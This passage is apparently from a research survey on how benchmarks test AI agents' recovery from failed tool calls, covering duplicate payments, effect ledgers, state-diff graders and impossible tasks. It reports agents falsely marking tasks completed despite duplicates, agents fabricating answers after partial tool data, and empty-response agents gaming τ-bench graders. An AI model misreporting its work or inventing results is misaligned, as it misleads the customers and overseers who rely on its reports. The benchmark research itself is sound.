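If a service does not accept keys, an agent can wait before checking. Li tested this with software that held back each repeated write for a set time, plus any read-back lag, and then checked whether the original had taken effect. The table gives the share of runs in which everything happened exactly once and the average simulated run length.

| Method | Original lands after 90 s | Minutes per run | Original lands after 40 s to 2 h | Minutes per run |
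| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent decides | 39% | 2.9 | 34% | 2.8 |
| Wait 1 minute | 43% | 3.2 | 42% | 2.9 |
| Wait 2 minutes | 99% | 3.8 | not tested | not tested |
| Wait 5 minutes | 99% | 6.2 | 67% | 6.1 |
| Wait 1 hour | not tested | not tested | 84% | 49.9 |
| Keys on every write, agent decides | 91% | 0.9 | 92% | 0.9 |

When the delay is short and the software's designer knows it, waiting works very well. It even did better than keys, because agents sometimes misuse keys. When delays vary widely, waiting an hour still left duplicates in 16% of runs, while keys did better in under a minute. Li chose the range of delays, so that figure would change with other assumptions. Any fixed wait will fail when the delay is longer than the wait.

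Waiting is also easier if the tool reports when an outcome is final. FinalityBench has a query that returns "unknown" until the payment has gone through or failed, and then always returns the correct outcome. The three language models that Sharma could evaluate used it in almost every run without being told to prefer it, and they usually waited for a definite answer. Gemini 3.6 Flash handled 93% of 86 runs exactly right, matching the best scripted policy, although it lost about twice as much money in the runs it got wrong. These models would probably have done worse with LIMBO's read-backs, which return "not there" while a change is still pending.

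Waiting for the query's answer can also lose money. The best scripted policy never ships before the payment is final, so it loses the sale when the answer comes after the delivery deadline. In those tasks it lost an average of $245 per order.

### Why UndoBench's results look so much worse

UndoBench and LIMBO seem to disagree about lost acknowledgements. With naive retry, Sah and colleagues found duplicates in 53% of runs with two small Llama models, and newer commercial models did no better. LIMBO's 0.5% is about a hundred times lower. The difference in models cannot explain this, because Gemini 3.8 Flash took part in both:

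| | UndoBench with naive retry | LIMBO |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who decides to resend a call | The harness, up to three times after any error | The model |
| Can the agent check first? | In 5 of 12 workflows, but naive retry never does | For every service except X |
| Runs with a duplicate, Gemini 3.8 Flash | 66% | 14% |

The 14% includes misleading server errors and half-finished batches. After a lost acknowledgement alone, all six frontier models in LIMBO together averaged 0.5%, so Gemini's rate cannot have been much above 3%.

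What seems to matter most is whether the agent or its surrounding software decides to resend a failed call. In UndoBench's main study, a failure added an average of 0.86 tool calls to a run but only 0.28 calls to the language model, so the harness must have made most of the extra tool calls. LIMBO tests this directly with a condition in which the surrounding software silently resends failed calls up to three times, as many standard programming libraries do. The share of runs in which everything happened exactly once fell from 77% to 51% for Claude Opus 5.5 and from 74% to 51% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. These models would have checked before resending, but the software had already created the duplicate by the time they saw an error.

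The instructions matter less, at least for strong models. When Li removed the sentence asking for every action to happen exactly once, the duplicate rate on faults that a read-back resolves rose from 4% to 7% for frontier models and from 29% to 51% for weaker ones. Such a sentence could hardly have helped in UndoBench with naive retry, because the harness resends the call regardless of what the model has read.

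Seven of UndoBench's workflows have no read-backs, so even a careful model could not find out whether a payment had gone through and would have to stop or risk a duplicate. When every service recognises keys, the two benchmarks largely agree. Duplicates vanished in UndoBench's experiment, which covered only lost acknowledgements, and nearly vanished in LIMBO. UndoBench's high duplicate rates are therefore good evidence about automatic retries on unprotected services, and LIMBO's low rates are good evidence about models that can check a service's state before they act. Neither set of rates measures how often AI agents in general duplicate payments.

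### Wrappers that check on the agent's behalf

A harness can do harm by resending calls, but it can also do some good by checking first. Mansoor and colleagues tested a wrapper, a layer of software between the model and its tools. After an unclear result, the wrapper waits briefly and checks whether the intended change is complete. It reports success if the change is complete, resends the call once with the same key if it isn't, and does not resend if the check is inconclusive.

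The 300 trials used one model, Gemini Flash-Lite, on two tasks: activating a customer's account, which includes sending exactly one welcome message, and recording an invoice. At the highest fault level, the wrapper cut the duplicate rate from 72% to 20% for account activation and from 76% to 20% for invoice recording. These gains are large partly because the baseline agent's prompt told it to retry without checking and to leave out the keys.

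A separate experiment on the customer task compared the wrapper with a simpler version that checks but never resends. The simpler version completed about 80% of tasks with a duplicate rate of 20%, while the full wrapper completed about 72% with a duplicate rate of 28%. The difference may be due to chance, or it may arise because the simulated timeouts came after the request had reached the service, which favours not resending.

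Li rebuilt this kind of wrapper in LIMBO, where the better models already checked for themselves, and the wrapper changed very little. The share of runs with everything done exactly once stayed at 77% for Claude Opus 5.5 and rose from 59% to 62% for MAI-Code 1.1 Flash.

A more elaborate wrapper raised MAI-Code to 76% but increased GPT-6 Sol's duplicate rate after late commits from 50% to 71%. The model received a message that the wrapper would verify the outcome before any retry, and GPT-6 Sol then asked the operator less often and retried more writes. Neither the wrapper's check nor the model's own could detect a request that was still in transit.

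Li gave one version of the wrapper access to the hidden state, including requests still in progress, but with LIMBO's original contracts it still reached only 87%. Nearly all of its remaining duplicates came from redelivery on writes without keys, which nothing on the agent's side can prevent.

### Publishing and varying the contract

A duplicate rate therefore means little without the contracts of the tools behind it. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution*, list the guarantees that matter when an agent has to recover. For a flight-booking tool, a benchmark would need to state:

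- whether the airline recognises repeated requests, and for how long
- whether the agent can look up bookings, and how soon a new one appears
- the longest time that a request can take to have its effect
- whether a reply means that the seat is booked or only that the request has arrived
- whether the agent can cancel, and whether it is safe to repeat a cancellation
- whether the airline checks the agent's permission when it accepts the request or when it makes the booking

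The benchmark should also publish what the agent reads about these guarantees, which may be incomplete. When Li removed the notes about lag and consistency from the tool descriptions, the duplicate rate rose from 22% to 34%, even though the tools worked exactly as before.

Publishing one set of contracts lets readers interpret the score, but it does not show how the agent would do with other tools. To show that, the designer has to run the same tasks and faults under at least two contracts, such as one with keys and one without. Wang did this with three model families. Tools that made their effects explicit and guarded against repeats reduced duplicates by 57 percentage points compared with plainer versions of the same tools. Finding an agent that does well under both contracts is more useful than finding one that does well only when the tools protect it.

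The benchmark also needs separate scores for faults that a read-back can resolve and faults that it cannot, because the mix of faults can change how a combined score ranks agents. GPT-5.6 Sol had a duplicate rate of 1% on resolvable faults and 65% on late commits, which a read-back cannot resolve. Gemini 3.8 Flash had rates of 14% and 59%. If four-fifths of the faults are resolvable, GPT-5.6 Sol looks clearly better, with a combined rate of 14% to Gemini's 23%. If four-fifths are late commits, Gemini comes out slightly ahead, with 50% to 52%. The gap on late commits is small enough to be chance, but the gap on resolvable faults is not, and the second mix hides it.

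When a benchmark includes faults that no read-back can resolve, it helps to report the best score that any agent could have reached. In the wrapper experiment, GPT-6 Sol handled 79% of the runs with faults exactly right. That score looks less mediocre beside the 88% that the same model reached with the same tools and a wrapper that could see everything.

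## How can a benchmark tell whether systems were left consistent?

Most studies so far concentrate on duplicates because they are easy to define and count. But an agent can leave an airline, a hotel and a bank with inconsistent records without duplicating anything. To detect this, a benchmark needs a list of the kinds of damage that can occur and a record that would show each one.

### Eight patterns of damage

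Trofimov and Novikov provide such a list. They look at a whole job, such as arranging a trip, which ends when the agent either settles on the result or abandons the job. Their catalogue describes eight ways in which the effects of the agent's actions can fail to fit that ending:

| Pattern | Example | Where a grader can find it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Duplicated | The agent pays an invoice, gets no reply and pays it again | The final state, unless the agent has had the second payment refunded |
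| Missing | The agent gets no reply from the hotel, assumes the booking worked and declares the trip ready, but there is no booking | The final state |
| Orphaned compensation | The agent refunds a payment without knowing whether it went through | Only the history, because the final state may be right by luck |
| Residue | The agent calls off the trip, but a non-refundable flight remains | The final state |
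| Premature | The agent sends a job offer before the manager has approved it | Only the history |
| Contaminated | The agent sends invitations that name a meeting room, then gives up the room | The final state, if it includes the text of the invitations |
| Conflicting | Two agents publish different edits of one document, each unaware of the other's | Only the history |
| Phantom | A supplier acts on an offer that the agent later withdraws | Often nowhere, because the supplier keeps its own records |

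After a timeout, an agent risks duplicating an effect if it sends the request again, leaving an effect missing if it assumes the request worked, and creating orphaned compensation if it undoes the request just in case. Waiting or asking somebody does no damage by itself.

Premature and conflicting effects are not always harmful. If the manager approves the job offer an hour after the agent sends it, the final state is the same as if the agent had waited. Trofimov and Novikov count these patterns as errors only under a standard that forbids taking the risk, so a benchmark has to specify in advance whether a task allows that risk.

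Detecting orphaned compensation requires an unusually detailed history. Suppose a payment goes through but its reply gets lost, and the agent issues a refund without checking. The effects are one payment and one refund, the same as if a careful agent had confirmed the payment before refunding it. To distinguish the two, the grader needs a record of what each agent had seen when it issued the refund. Trofimov and Novikov therefore record events in the outside world separately from the agent's knowledge of them, which can be "confirmed", "failed" or "unknown".

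The catalogue leaves out ordinary mistakes, such as booking a flight to the wrong city. A benchmark has to check for these too.

### One flight, three graders

Suppose a traveller has €1,500 in the bank and a hotel reservation for a different trip, and asks an agent to book a €900 flight. The booking request times out, so the agent sends it again, and both requests go through. The agent then notices the second booking and cancels it, and the airline deletes it and refunds the fare.

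| Event | Bank balance | Flight bookings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Start | €1,500 | 0 |
| The first request takes effect | €600 | 1 |
| The repeated request takes effect | −€300 | 2 |
| The agent cancels the second booking | €600 | 1 |

The final state is the same as if the agent had booked one flight and stopped. But the traveller was overdrawn in the meantime, and the bank might have refused a rent payment.

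A grader could examine this run in three ways. The simplest is to check the records the task is about against the goal, which here means checking whether the traveller has a booking for the right flight. A grader can also compare snapshots of every record from the start and the end, allowing only the changes the task calls for, in this case one new booking and €900 less in the bank. The third option is an effect ledger, which lists every effect in order, including those the agent later reversed.

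Their verdicts differ as follows:

| What happened | Goal check | Full difference | Effect ledger |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The agent booked one flight | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| It booked one flight and also cancelled the hotel for the other trip | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| It booked two flights and kept both | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| It booked two flights, then cancelled one and got a refund | Pass | Pass | Shows a duplicate |

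A goal check can be stricter than this. τ-bench compares the entire database with a goal database, so it would fail the runs with the cancelled hotel and the two remaining flights.

With a full difference, the result in the last row depends on how the airline stores cancellations. If the airline keeps the second booking on file and marks it "cancelled", the difference contains an extra record and the run fails. This is why adding and then cancelling a booking made all six airline tasks fail in the τ²-bench experiment described earlier.

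A ledger lets the benchmark's designer make that decision instead. In LIMBO, Li scores each run in two ways. For each effect the task requires, let n be the number of times it should happen, x the number of times it did, and s the number still in place at the end.

- Task success means that s ≥ n for every required effect and that the agent damaged no unrelated records.
- Exactly-once success means that, in addition, x ≤ n for every required effect.

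In the example, n = 1, x = 2 and s = 1, so the run has task success but not exactly-once success. If the agent had kept both flights, s would be 2, and the two scores would be the same. Li therefore also counts the duplicates left at the end, zero for the agent that cleaned up and one for the agent that didn't. A benchmark can use this count to give the first agent some credit without ignoring the double charge.

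### Comparing everything before and after

In *Agent-Diff*, Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson (2026) built a benchmark around full differences. It has 224 tasks in working copies of the office services Slack, Box, Linear and Google Calendar. In one task, the agent must find two copies of a file about Argentina's 2001 economic crisis, delete the misfiled copy and tag the other.

The test software takes a snapshot of every table before and after the run, and sorts the changes into added, deleted and modified records. Each task lists the expected changes and how many records each should affect. Checking these counts would have caught the duplicate payment requests that AppWorld's dinner task accepts.

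Any change not on the list sets the task's score to zero. An agent that satisfies eight of ten checks but also deletes an unrelated file gets 0. The only exceptions are fields the designers chose to ignore, such as the time of the last update. Without these exceptions, almost every correct run would fail.

τ-bench seems to catch unrelated changes, since any such change would make its final database differ from the goal, although Pysklo and colleagues argue that it does not check for them. The advantage of Agent-Diff's lists is instead that they can accept any final state that meets the stated conditions.

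Nine models scored between 38 and 88 out of 100 on Agent-Diff when given no documentation for the services. Newer models have since replaced most of them, so the grading method will stay relevant longer than the ranking.

A full comparison of the state before and after a run also covers only what the simulated services store. Agent-Diff leaves out notifications, on the grounds that the agent cannot see them. Suppose an agent invites twelve people to a meeting by mistake and then deletes the meeting. If the simulated calendar removes the record, the comparison shows no change, even though on the real service twelve people may have received an email.

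*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) presents ThinkingBox-Bench, a larger Microsoft benchmark with 507 tasks. (This is not the Li who created LIMBO.) The agent works for one of five fictional companies, including a hotel chain and a car insurer, and talks to a simulated customer or employee. It may have to refund part of an order, change a booking or register an insurance claim. Tasks take four to nine actions on average, depending on the company.

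At the end of a run, the grader compares the database with a single correct version prepared in advance. The agent's steps don't affect the grade, but a missing record, a duplicate support ticket or a change to someone else's order fails the run. Like Agent-Diff, this method catches unrelated damage. However, each task can have only one correct ending, so Li and colleagues excluded tasks with several defensible ones. This seriously limits a test of recovery, because an agent that can't find a rental car might reasonably either cancel the whole trip or keep the flight and the hotel.

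Claude Opus 5 passed 66.5% of its runs, GPT-5.4 65.4% and GPT-6 Astra 58.3%. Li and colleagues sorted the failed runs by their most prominent problem. On average across 14 models, the agent did not recover from a tool error, an unmet condition or an unsuccessful search in 80% of failed runs, and made the wrong change in another 10%. These labels describe what is visible in the run and may not identify the cause of the failure. Still, agents often seem to have trouble recovering even when nobody injects failures.

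### What *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* found

An effect ledger has to come from the services, because the agent's software may not know what happened. Xu's study from November 2026 shows what the designer can learn by comparing the two. Xu's runtime carries out three kinds of action on a test system: it adds an alert to a list, updates a support ticket, or moves a case from one status to another. The test system records every effect in a database of its own, separate from the runtime's log. Xu then defines the outcomes by comparing the records:

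| Outcome | What the test system recorded | What the runtime concluded |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | Exactly one valid effect | The action is complete |
| Duplicate | More than one effect for the same action | Anything |
| Lost | No effect | The action is complete |
| Orphaned | An effect | Its log has no final entry |
| Ambiguous | An effect or none | It cannot determine whether there was an effect |

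Xu injected ten classes of fault. Four directly affect the action or its reply: a crash after the runtime reserves the action, a crash just before the effect, a lost or delayed reply, and a crash just after the effect. The other six are repeated delivery, a failure to complete the log entry, a pause or forced stop, invalid permission, a failure to save evidence, and tampering with saved evidence.

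There were 7,513 runs on Windows and the same number on Linux, including 4,000 on each platform that had no fault and served as a comparison. The 96 recorded model responses that Xu replayed came from 24 cases and amounted to only 42 distinct actions. The runs therefore test one runtime thoroughly, but they don't cover 7,513 independent situations. The matching results on Windows and Linux mainly show that the runtime behaves consistently.

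Xu compared the full runtime with three simpler versions and with versions that each lacked one group of features. The number of runs differs between columns because each measure applies to different faults. All figures are per platform.

| Version of the runtime | Repeated effects | Orphaned effects | Ambiguous outcomes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Each of the three simpler versions | 117 of 200 | 100 of 100 | 34 of 100 |
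| Without the action log and related steps | 0 of 300 | 170 of 170 | 0 of 100 |
| With the log, but without reconciliation | 0 of 200 | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| Full version | 0 of 200 | 0 of 170 | 0 of 100 |

A benchmark that counted only duplicates would give the last three versions perfect scores, because the test system recognised repeated requests in each of them and nothing happened twice. But the version without reconciliation could not resolve any of the 100 crashes that came just after an effect. If the action had been a hotel booking, the room would have been booked once, but the agent could not have confirmed this to the traveller.

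The full version reached the correct final status in all 300 runs that tested recovery, while the version without the log did so in 200.

The table leaves out lost and delayed replies because Xu could not confirm that these faults had occurred in the original runs. Xu then did a separate set of runs with better records. In these, each simpler version repeated effects in 66 of 100 runs, while the full version repeated none. Without reconciliation, the outcome was ambiguous in all 100 Linux runs and in all 99 Windows runs that produced a result.

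### Why counting duplicates is not enough

An agent can avoid every duplicate by never resending anything, or by doing nothing at all, so a benchmark that counts duplicates must also count missing effects. Xu's results show that it must also count cases in which the effects are right but nobody knows they are.

A duplicate in the ledger may also be harmless. In the runs with lost replies, the simpler versions repeated every alert and every ticket update. The second alert is clearly unwanted, but writing the same text to a ticket twice leaves the ticket as it was after the first update. Xu's ledger still contains two effects, while a full difference would show nothing wrong with the ticket. Both results are correct, because the ledger counts effects and the difference compares states. The designer has to decide for each task whether a repeated write matters, as it would if each update sent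 the customer an email.

When the action was to change a case's status, the simpler versions caused no duplicates. The test system accepts such a change only if the case still has its old status, so it rejected every repeat without the runtime's involvement. This is another reason to publish the tool contract alongside the duplicate rate.

A single combined measure can hide what went wrong. Xu reports how often the action took effect exactly once and the runtime also marked it as complete. The full version met both conditions in 175 of 200 runs, and the simplest version in 49. In the other 25 runs, the full version carried out the action exactly once but never marked it as complete, while the simplest version met both conditions. A reader who saw only the combined score might conclude that the full version had lost or repeated those 25 actions.

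The full runtime is designed to mark an action as complete only with saved evidence. When Xu made it fail to save evidence, the runtime left 75 of 100 actions unresolved. It also handled only about one-seventh as many actions per second as the simplest version. Whether this safeguard justifies the unresolved actions and slower processing depends on the application, since an unresolved alert matters less than an unresolved wire transfer. A benchmark can inform this decision by reporting duplicates, missing effects and unresolved outcomes separately.

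### The agent's report as a separate measurement

A correct ledger does not show whether the agent told the customer the truth. In ThinkingBox-Bench, the grader does not check the final message in 477 of the 507 tasks. Li and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could make the right changes, describe them wrongly and still pass. A customer who is wrongly told that a refund failed might ask for it again.

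The opposite error is probably more common. Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* gives the example of a hotel guest who asks for a quiet room. The agent says it has added the request, but the field for special requests is still empty. The database comparison correctly fails this run, but it would also fail an agent that tried to add the request, couldn't, and told the guest to phone the hotel.

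To distinguish these cases, Li's LIMBO has the agent end each run with a structured report that gives a status, such as "completed", and lists any operations whose outcome the agent considers uncertain. A program can compare the report with the ledger, so no judge has to interpret the agent's wording.

In LIMBO's main experiment, 1,279 runs produced at least one duplicate. The agent reported the task as completed in 90% of these runs, and in 80% it also listed nothing as uncertain. Someone who read only those reports would have had no reason to look for a duplicate.

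Not all of these reports were careless, because an agent cannot notice a redelivery. But an agent that resends a payment after a timeout knows that the first request might still go through, so it could have listed the payment as uncertain. A fair benchmark would therefore record both whether the report is true and whether the agent had evidence that should have made it doubt the report.

### Agents that invent results when tools fail

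An agent's report matters even more when the task is to find something out. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) tested how agents report results after a tool has failed. Its test environment, RetryRealistic, has real files with real access permissions, small databases, a local web server and a restricted command line. The agents had eight tools and 30 tasks. Each task had a known correct answer and another way to reach it if a tool failed.

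The nine types of fault included timeouts, denied permissions, locked databases and replies with some of the data missing. Four models ran each task three times with every type of fault that applied to it, for 2,100 runs with faults in total. Claude Opus 5.5 then compared the agents' final answers with the correct ones. It classed an answer as fabricated if the agent asserted something wrong or unsupported, and as an honest failure if the agent said the data was unavailable or gave no result.

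| Model | Correct (%) | Honest failure (%) | Fabricated (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek V4 | 67.6 | 26.9 | 5.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 62.9 | 18.1 | 19.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 33.0 | 48.4 | 18.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.9 | 55.2 | 25.9 |

Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 gave correct answers almost equally often, but about half of Haiku's failures were fabrications, compared with about a sixth of DeepSeek's. A benchmark that reported only success rates would not show this difference. The strongest current models may well fabricate less, but the difference suggests that a high success rate does not guarantee it.

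Outcomes depended heavily on the type of fault. When a tool returned only part of the data, 38.3% of runs ended in a fabrication. In one such run, the agent received half the rows of a sales table, added them up and reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750. When the computer denied access to a file, only 15.3% of runs ended in a fabrication and 78.1% in an honest failure.

The 38.3% probably understates the problem, because the partial-data fault changed nothing in more than a quarter of the runs where it occurred, for example when the reply had only one row. "Fabricated" is a rather strong word for the revenue example, since the agent did the sum correctly but didn't notice that rows were missing, though anyone who relies on the revenue figure is still misled.

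Kaynar and colleagues tested whether the content of the reply was responsible by making the same call fail in three ways. Agents fabricated an answer in 35.2% of runs when the reply contained misleading partial data, 19.8% when it was empty and 16.0% when it said that the data was unavailable. This is better evidence than the comparison between fault types, since only the reply changed. Many agents seem to accept a plausible reply without checking whether it is complete.

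Kaynar and colleagues also tried to reduce fabrication, which initially occurred at an overall rate of 17.3%. An instruction to be honest about missing data lowered the rate to 13.7% but did not help with partial data, presumably because an agent can't report a problem it hasn't detected. When the agents had to act without writing out their reasoning, the rate rose to 25.6%. The lowest rate, 10.8%, came from combining a second model that monitored the agent with code that checked whether the figures in the answer appeared in the tools' output or followed from it. Even this did little against partial data, because a total based on half the rows does follow from the rows the agent received.

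A report is much easier for a benchmark to grade against a known fact than by the impression it makes. When Kaynar and colleagues asked two language models to classify the agents' behaviour into categories such as "retry loop" and "drift", the models agreed on only 67% of runs. They agreed on 94% when they compared final answers with the correct ones.

RetryRealistic grades answers, not the resulting state, so it cannot show whether an agent left a duplicate. LIMBO and RetryRealistic each measure half of the same problem, and a test of recovery needs to measure both halves.

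### Does reading the transcript still help?

A grader that has a ledger and the agent's report may still need the rest of the transcript. Setia, Neekhra and Gupta (2026) offer some evidence for this in *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World*. They studied agents that did something harmful, such as stealing files or deleting data, so their results apply to failed tool calls only by analogy. One language model judged each run from the transcript. A second copy could not see the transcript but could inspect the files and other records the agent left behind.

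There were 127 confirmed harms on which both judges gave a verdict:

| | Found from the transcript | Not found from the transcript |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Found from the final state | 66 | 33 |
| Not found from the final state | 10 | 18 |

Inspecting the final state caught 78% of the harms, reading the transcript caught 60%, and doing both caught 86%. In most of the ten harms found only from the transcript, the agent had complied with a harmful instruction but left the environment unchanged. But inspecting the state also produced more false alarms. Among 86 harmless runs in one of the test environments, the judge that inspected the state raised 14, while the judge that read the transcript raised six.

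A single judge given both the transcript and access to the environment did not work as well as two separate judges. Across 150 runs, it checked the environment about half as often as the judge without the transcript, perhaps because the answers already seemed to be in the transcript. This suggests that a benchmark should first grade the state of the environment without reference to what the agent said, then compare the agent's report with that result.

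In one case, the judge that inspected the final state could not tell that the agent had deleted a file, because that state looked the same as if the file had never existed. Comparing it with a snapshot from the start of the run would have revealed the deletion.

### What no ledger in a sandbox can record

A ledger records only what happens inside the benchmark's simulated services. Suppose an agent sends a supplier an offer, the supplier orders materials, and the agent then withdraws the offer. The ledger shows the offer and the withdrawal, so everything appears to be in order, but it doesn't show the materials left in the supplier's warehouse.

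Trofimov and Novikov call this phantom compensation and conclude that the agent cannot reliably undo it with its own tools. The only general protection is to control who sees an effect before it is final.

A designer can add a simulated supplier, but it will react only in ways the designer foresaw. The simulated people in existing benchmarks are also easier to deal with than real people. Those in ThinkingBox-Bench always cooperate and never change their minds, and LIMBO's human operator, when available, always tells the truth. A real customer who sees two charges might phone the bank and block the card before the agent can arrange a refund.

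The test system's ledger cannot measure how much harm an effect did. Xu points out that each entry represents a completed operation, not a business loss. A duplicate alert therefore counts the same as a duplicate wire transfer unless the designer gives them different weights.

Ledgers are also much harder to keep outside a sandbox, where nobody controls all the services. Trofimov and Novikov examined 98,291 tools that servers offer to agents through the Model Context Protocol. The protocol has four standard labels that describe a tool's behaviour, such as "read-only" and "idempotent". One publisher accounted for 45% of the tools, and 47% of the rest had no labels. Even when a tool has all four, an agent cannot learn from them how to check whether an action took effect or how to reverse it.

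For every effect that the agent later reversed, the sandbox's ledger can record its exposure, meaning who could see it and for how long. An offer that the agent withdrew before the supplier could open it is much less worrying than one that was visible for a day, although both leave the same final state. This record would show in which runs the supplier had time to act, but not what a real supplier would have done.

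## What counts as success when the task cannot be completed?

An effect ledger shows what an agent changed, but not whether the agent should have finished the task, and some tasks cannot be finished. If the only suitable flight is full, the best an agent can do is book nothing and tell the customer why. A benchmark that counts only completed tasks gives this agent the same score of zero as one that pays for a hotel, fails to get the flight and leaves the hotel booked.

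### Reaching the goal and leaving consistent records

Suppose an agent has to book flights for three friends who will travel only if all of them can go. The agent reaches the goal if each friend has a seat. It leaves consistent records if no effect is missing, duplicated or stray. All four combinations are possible:

| | Records consistent | Records inconsistent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Goal reached | Each friend has one seat | Each friend has a seat, and one has paid for a second |
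| Goal not reached | The third flight is full, and the agent has cancelled the first two bookings | The third flight is full, and the first two bookings still stand |

If the grader checks only the goal, an agent can do well by resending every request whose outcome is unclear until each friend has a seat, however many extra seats it buys. An agent can pass a check for consistency alone by never booking anything. Requiring both the goal and consistency rules out these strategies, but then every agent fails when a flight is full, including one that cleans up perfectly.

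A benchmark can require both completion and consistency on solvable tasks and only consistency on impossible ones, but the average score may still mislead. Suppose half of the tasks are impossible. An agent that does nothing passes all the impossible tasks and scores 50%. An agent that passes every solvable task but leaves partial changes behind on every impossible one also scores 50%. If the benchmark reports the two kinds of task separately, the idle agent scores 0% on solvable tasks and 100% on impossible ones, while the other agent scores the reverse.

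### An agent that does nothing

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, July 2025) found this loophole in τ-bench by testing an agent that returns only empty responses. The agent passed 38% of the airline tasks (about 19 of 50) and 6% of the retail tasks (about 7 of 115). An agent based on GPT-4o scored slightly lower on the airline tasks, at 35%.

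The tasks the idle agent passed are deliberately impossible. In one type, a customer wants to change a non-refundable ticket, and the airline's rules forbid it. The goal database is therefore identical to the starting database, so an agent can pass by doing nothing. A good agent would also leave the database unchanged, but only after looking up the ticket and explaining the rule to the customer.

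An agent can also pass because the conversation ends too early. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, found τ-bench runs in which the simulated customer confirmed an action and ended the conversation in the same message. The agent never got to carry out the action, but some of these runs passed by accident.

Zhu and colleagues recommend that benchmarks publish the score of a trivial agent, which costs almost nothing to run. At least seven of the ten benchmarks they assessed had not done so.

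Later versions of τ-bench have probably narrowed the loophole, but there is no good evidence that they closed it. According to Inspect Evals' *Tau2*, the documentation for a version of τ²-bench in the UK AI Security Institute's testing software, a language model also checks airline tasks against goals written in ordinary language. Whether this check helps depends on how the goals are worded. A silent agent would fail a goal like "the agent explains that the ticket cannot be changed" but satisfy "the agent does not change the ticket".

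The telecom tasks have a better safeguard. According to *Tau3 Bench*, a third-party guide, if the task generator creates a fault that nobody can repair, the grader requires the agent to transfer the customer to a human, so an agent that does nothing fails the task.

Barres and colleagues released τ³-bench in March 2026 with more than 75 corrections to older tasks, including fixes for impossible constraints and missing fallbacks. The corrections draw on *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025), which found that mistakes in steps that change data are especially harmful. Each additional one cut the odds of success by up to 92% in airline tasks and 96% in retail tasks. The τ³-bench announcement gives no score for an agent that does nothing, so it is unclear how many airline tasks such an agent still passes.

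Princeton's *τ-bench (airline, clean)* keeps 26 of the original 50 airline tasks. It drops tasks for faults such as wrong answer keys and ambiguous instructions, but not for being passable by an agent that does nothing.

### Impossible by accident

A task can also be impossible because its designer made a mistake. *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?* (2026) examines 639 scored tasks from the development of Terminal-Bench 3. No agent had passed 125 of them, for several reasons:

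| Reason that no agent had passed | Tasks |
| --- | --- |
| Apparently a real gap in the agents' abilities | 78 |
| The designer's own solution failed | 14 |
| Technical faults in the test system spoiled most attempts | 8 |
| Only exploiting the grader would have worked | 4 |
| Not enough evidence that the task could be solved | 21 |

A designer can check that a task is solvable by running a reference solution. An impossible task has no solution, but the designer can still write a script that reaches the best possible outcome. For the three friends, this script would book two flights, fail to get the third, cancel the first two and report what happened. The grader should pass this script and fail an agent that does nothing, because a grader that passes both isn't testing recovery.

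### How Robust Agent Compensation works

Perera and colleagues ran into the problem of impossible tasks when they tested RAC, their software for undoing an agent's earlier steps, which they presented in May 2026. RAC sits between the agent and its tools and works as follows:

1. When the agent calls a tool, RAC adds the call to a permanent log. It then marks the call as completed or failed and stores any result.
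2. If a call fails and the error looks temporary, RAC retries it, with pauses between attempts.
3. If this doesn't work, RAC asks a language model for an alternative tool and tries that.
4. If there is no working alternative, RAC goes through the log and undoes the completed calls in reverse order, so that it undoes each step before any earlier step it depended on.
5. RAC adds a summary of the failure and the cancellations to the text that the agent reads next.

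If the third friend's flight is full, RAC finds the other two bookings in the log and cancels the second friend's flight, then the first friend's. The model doesn't have to keep track of either booking, which is useful because a long history of errors and retries can lead it to make mistakes.

For each cancellation, RAC needs a tool and the inputs for it. A developer can specify these in the agent's settings or in the tool's description. Otherwise a language model infers them, as it did in most of the tests. Ordinary code controls the rollback, but a model can still choose the wrong cancellation tool or the wrong booking reference.

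Two weaknesses in the design matter for testing. After a lost acknowledgement, RAC records the call as failed even though the booking exists, so a rollback of completed calls would miss it. If a cancellation fails, the published pseudocode stops the rollback and reports an error. For example, if the airline refuses to cancel the second friend's flight, RAC never tries to cancel the first friend's.

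### Three added tasks

Perera and colleagues tested RAC on τ²-bench and on REALM-Bench, a set of 11 planning and scheduling tasks in areas such as logistics and disaster relief. REALM-Bench includes disruptions but no working tools, so they wrote their own.

Neither benchmark had failures that the task description did not mention. In addition, every REALM-Bench task remains solvable if the agent retries, so an agent never has to give up and clean up. They therefore added three tasks:

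- In P12, an agent schedules jobs on three machines that can break down temporarily. Retrying solves the problem.
- In P13, the breakdowns are permanent. The agent has to recognise that it cannot finish and stop without leaving side effects.
- In P14, the "Grand Rollback", an agent books flights for three people one at a time. The third booking always fails, so the agent has to cancel the first two.

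P12 and P13 work well together, because an agent that always gives up fails P12 and one that never gives up fails P13.

P14 needs a partner of this kind. The database in P14 starts with no bookings and should end with none, so an agent that never tried to book anything would pass a check of the final state. The simplest remedy is to add a version in which the third booking succeeds. The grader could also use an effect ledger to confirm that the agent made the first two bookings before cancelling them, but this would penalise an agent that sensibly checked all three flights before paying for any.

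### Results of the added tasks

Perera and colleagues compared RAC with three other systems. One was a plain agent built with LangGraph, a popular agent framework. Another was the same agent with instructions and examples about recovery in its prompt. The last was SagaLLM, which plans the whole task in advance. The table gives the number of successful runs out of three with each model:

| System | P12, Gemini 2.5 Flash | P12, GPT-5.4 | P13, Gemini 2.5 Flash | P13, GPT-5.4 | P14, Gemini 2.5 Flash | P14, GPT-5.4 |
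| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain agent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent with recovery instructions | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| SagaLLM | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| RAC | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 |

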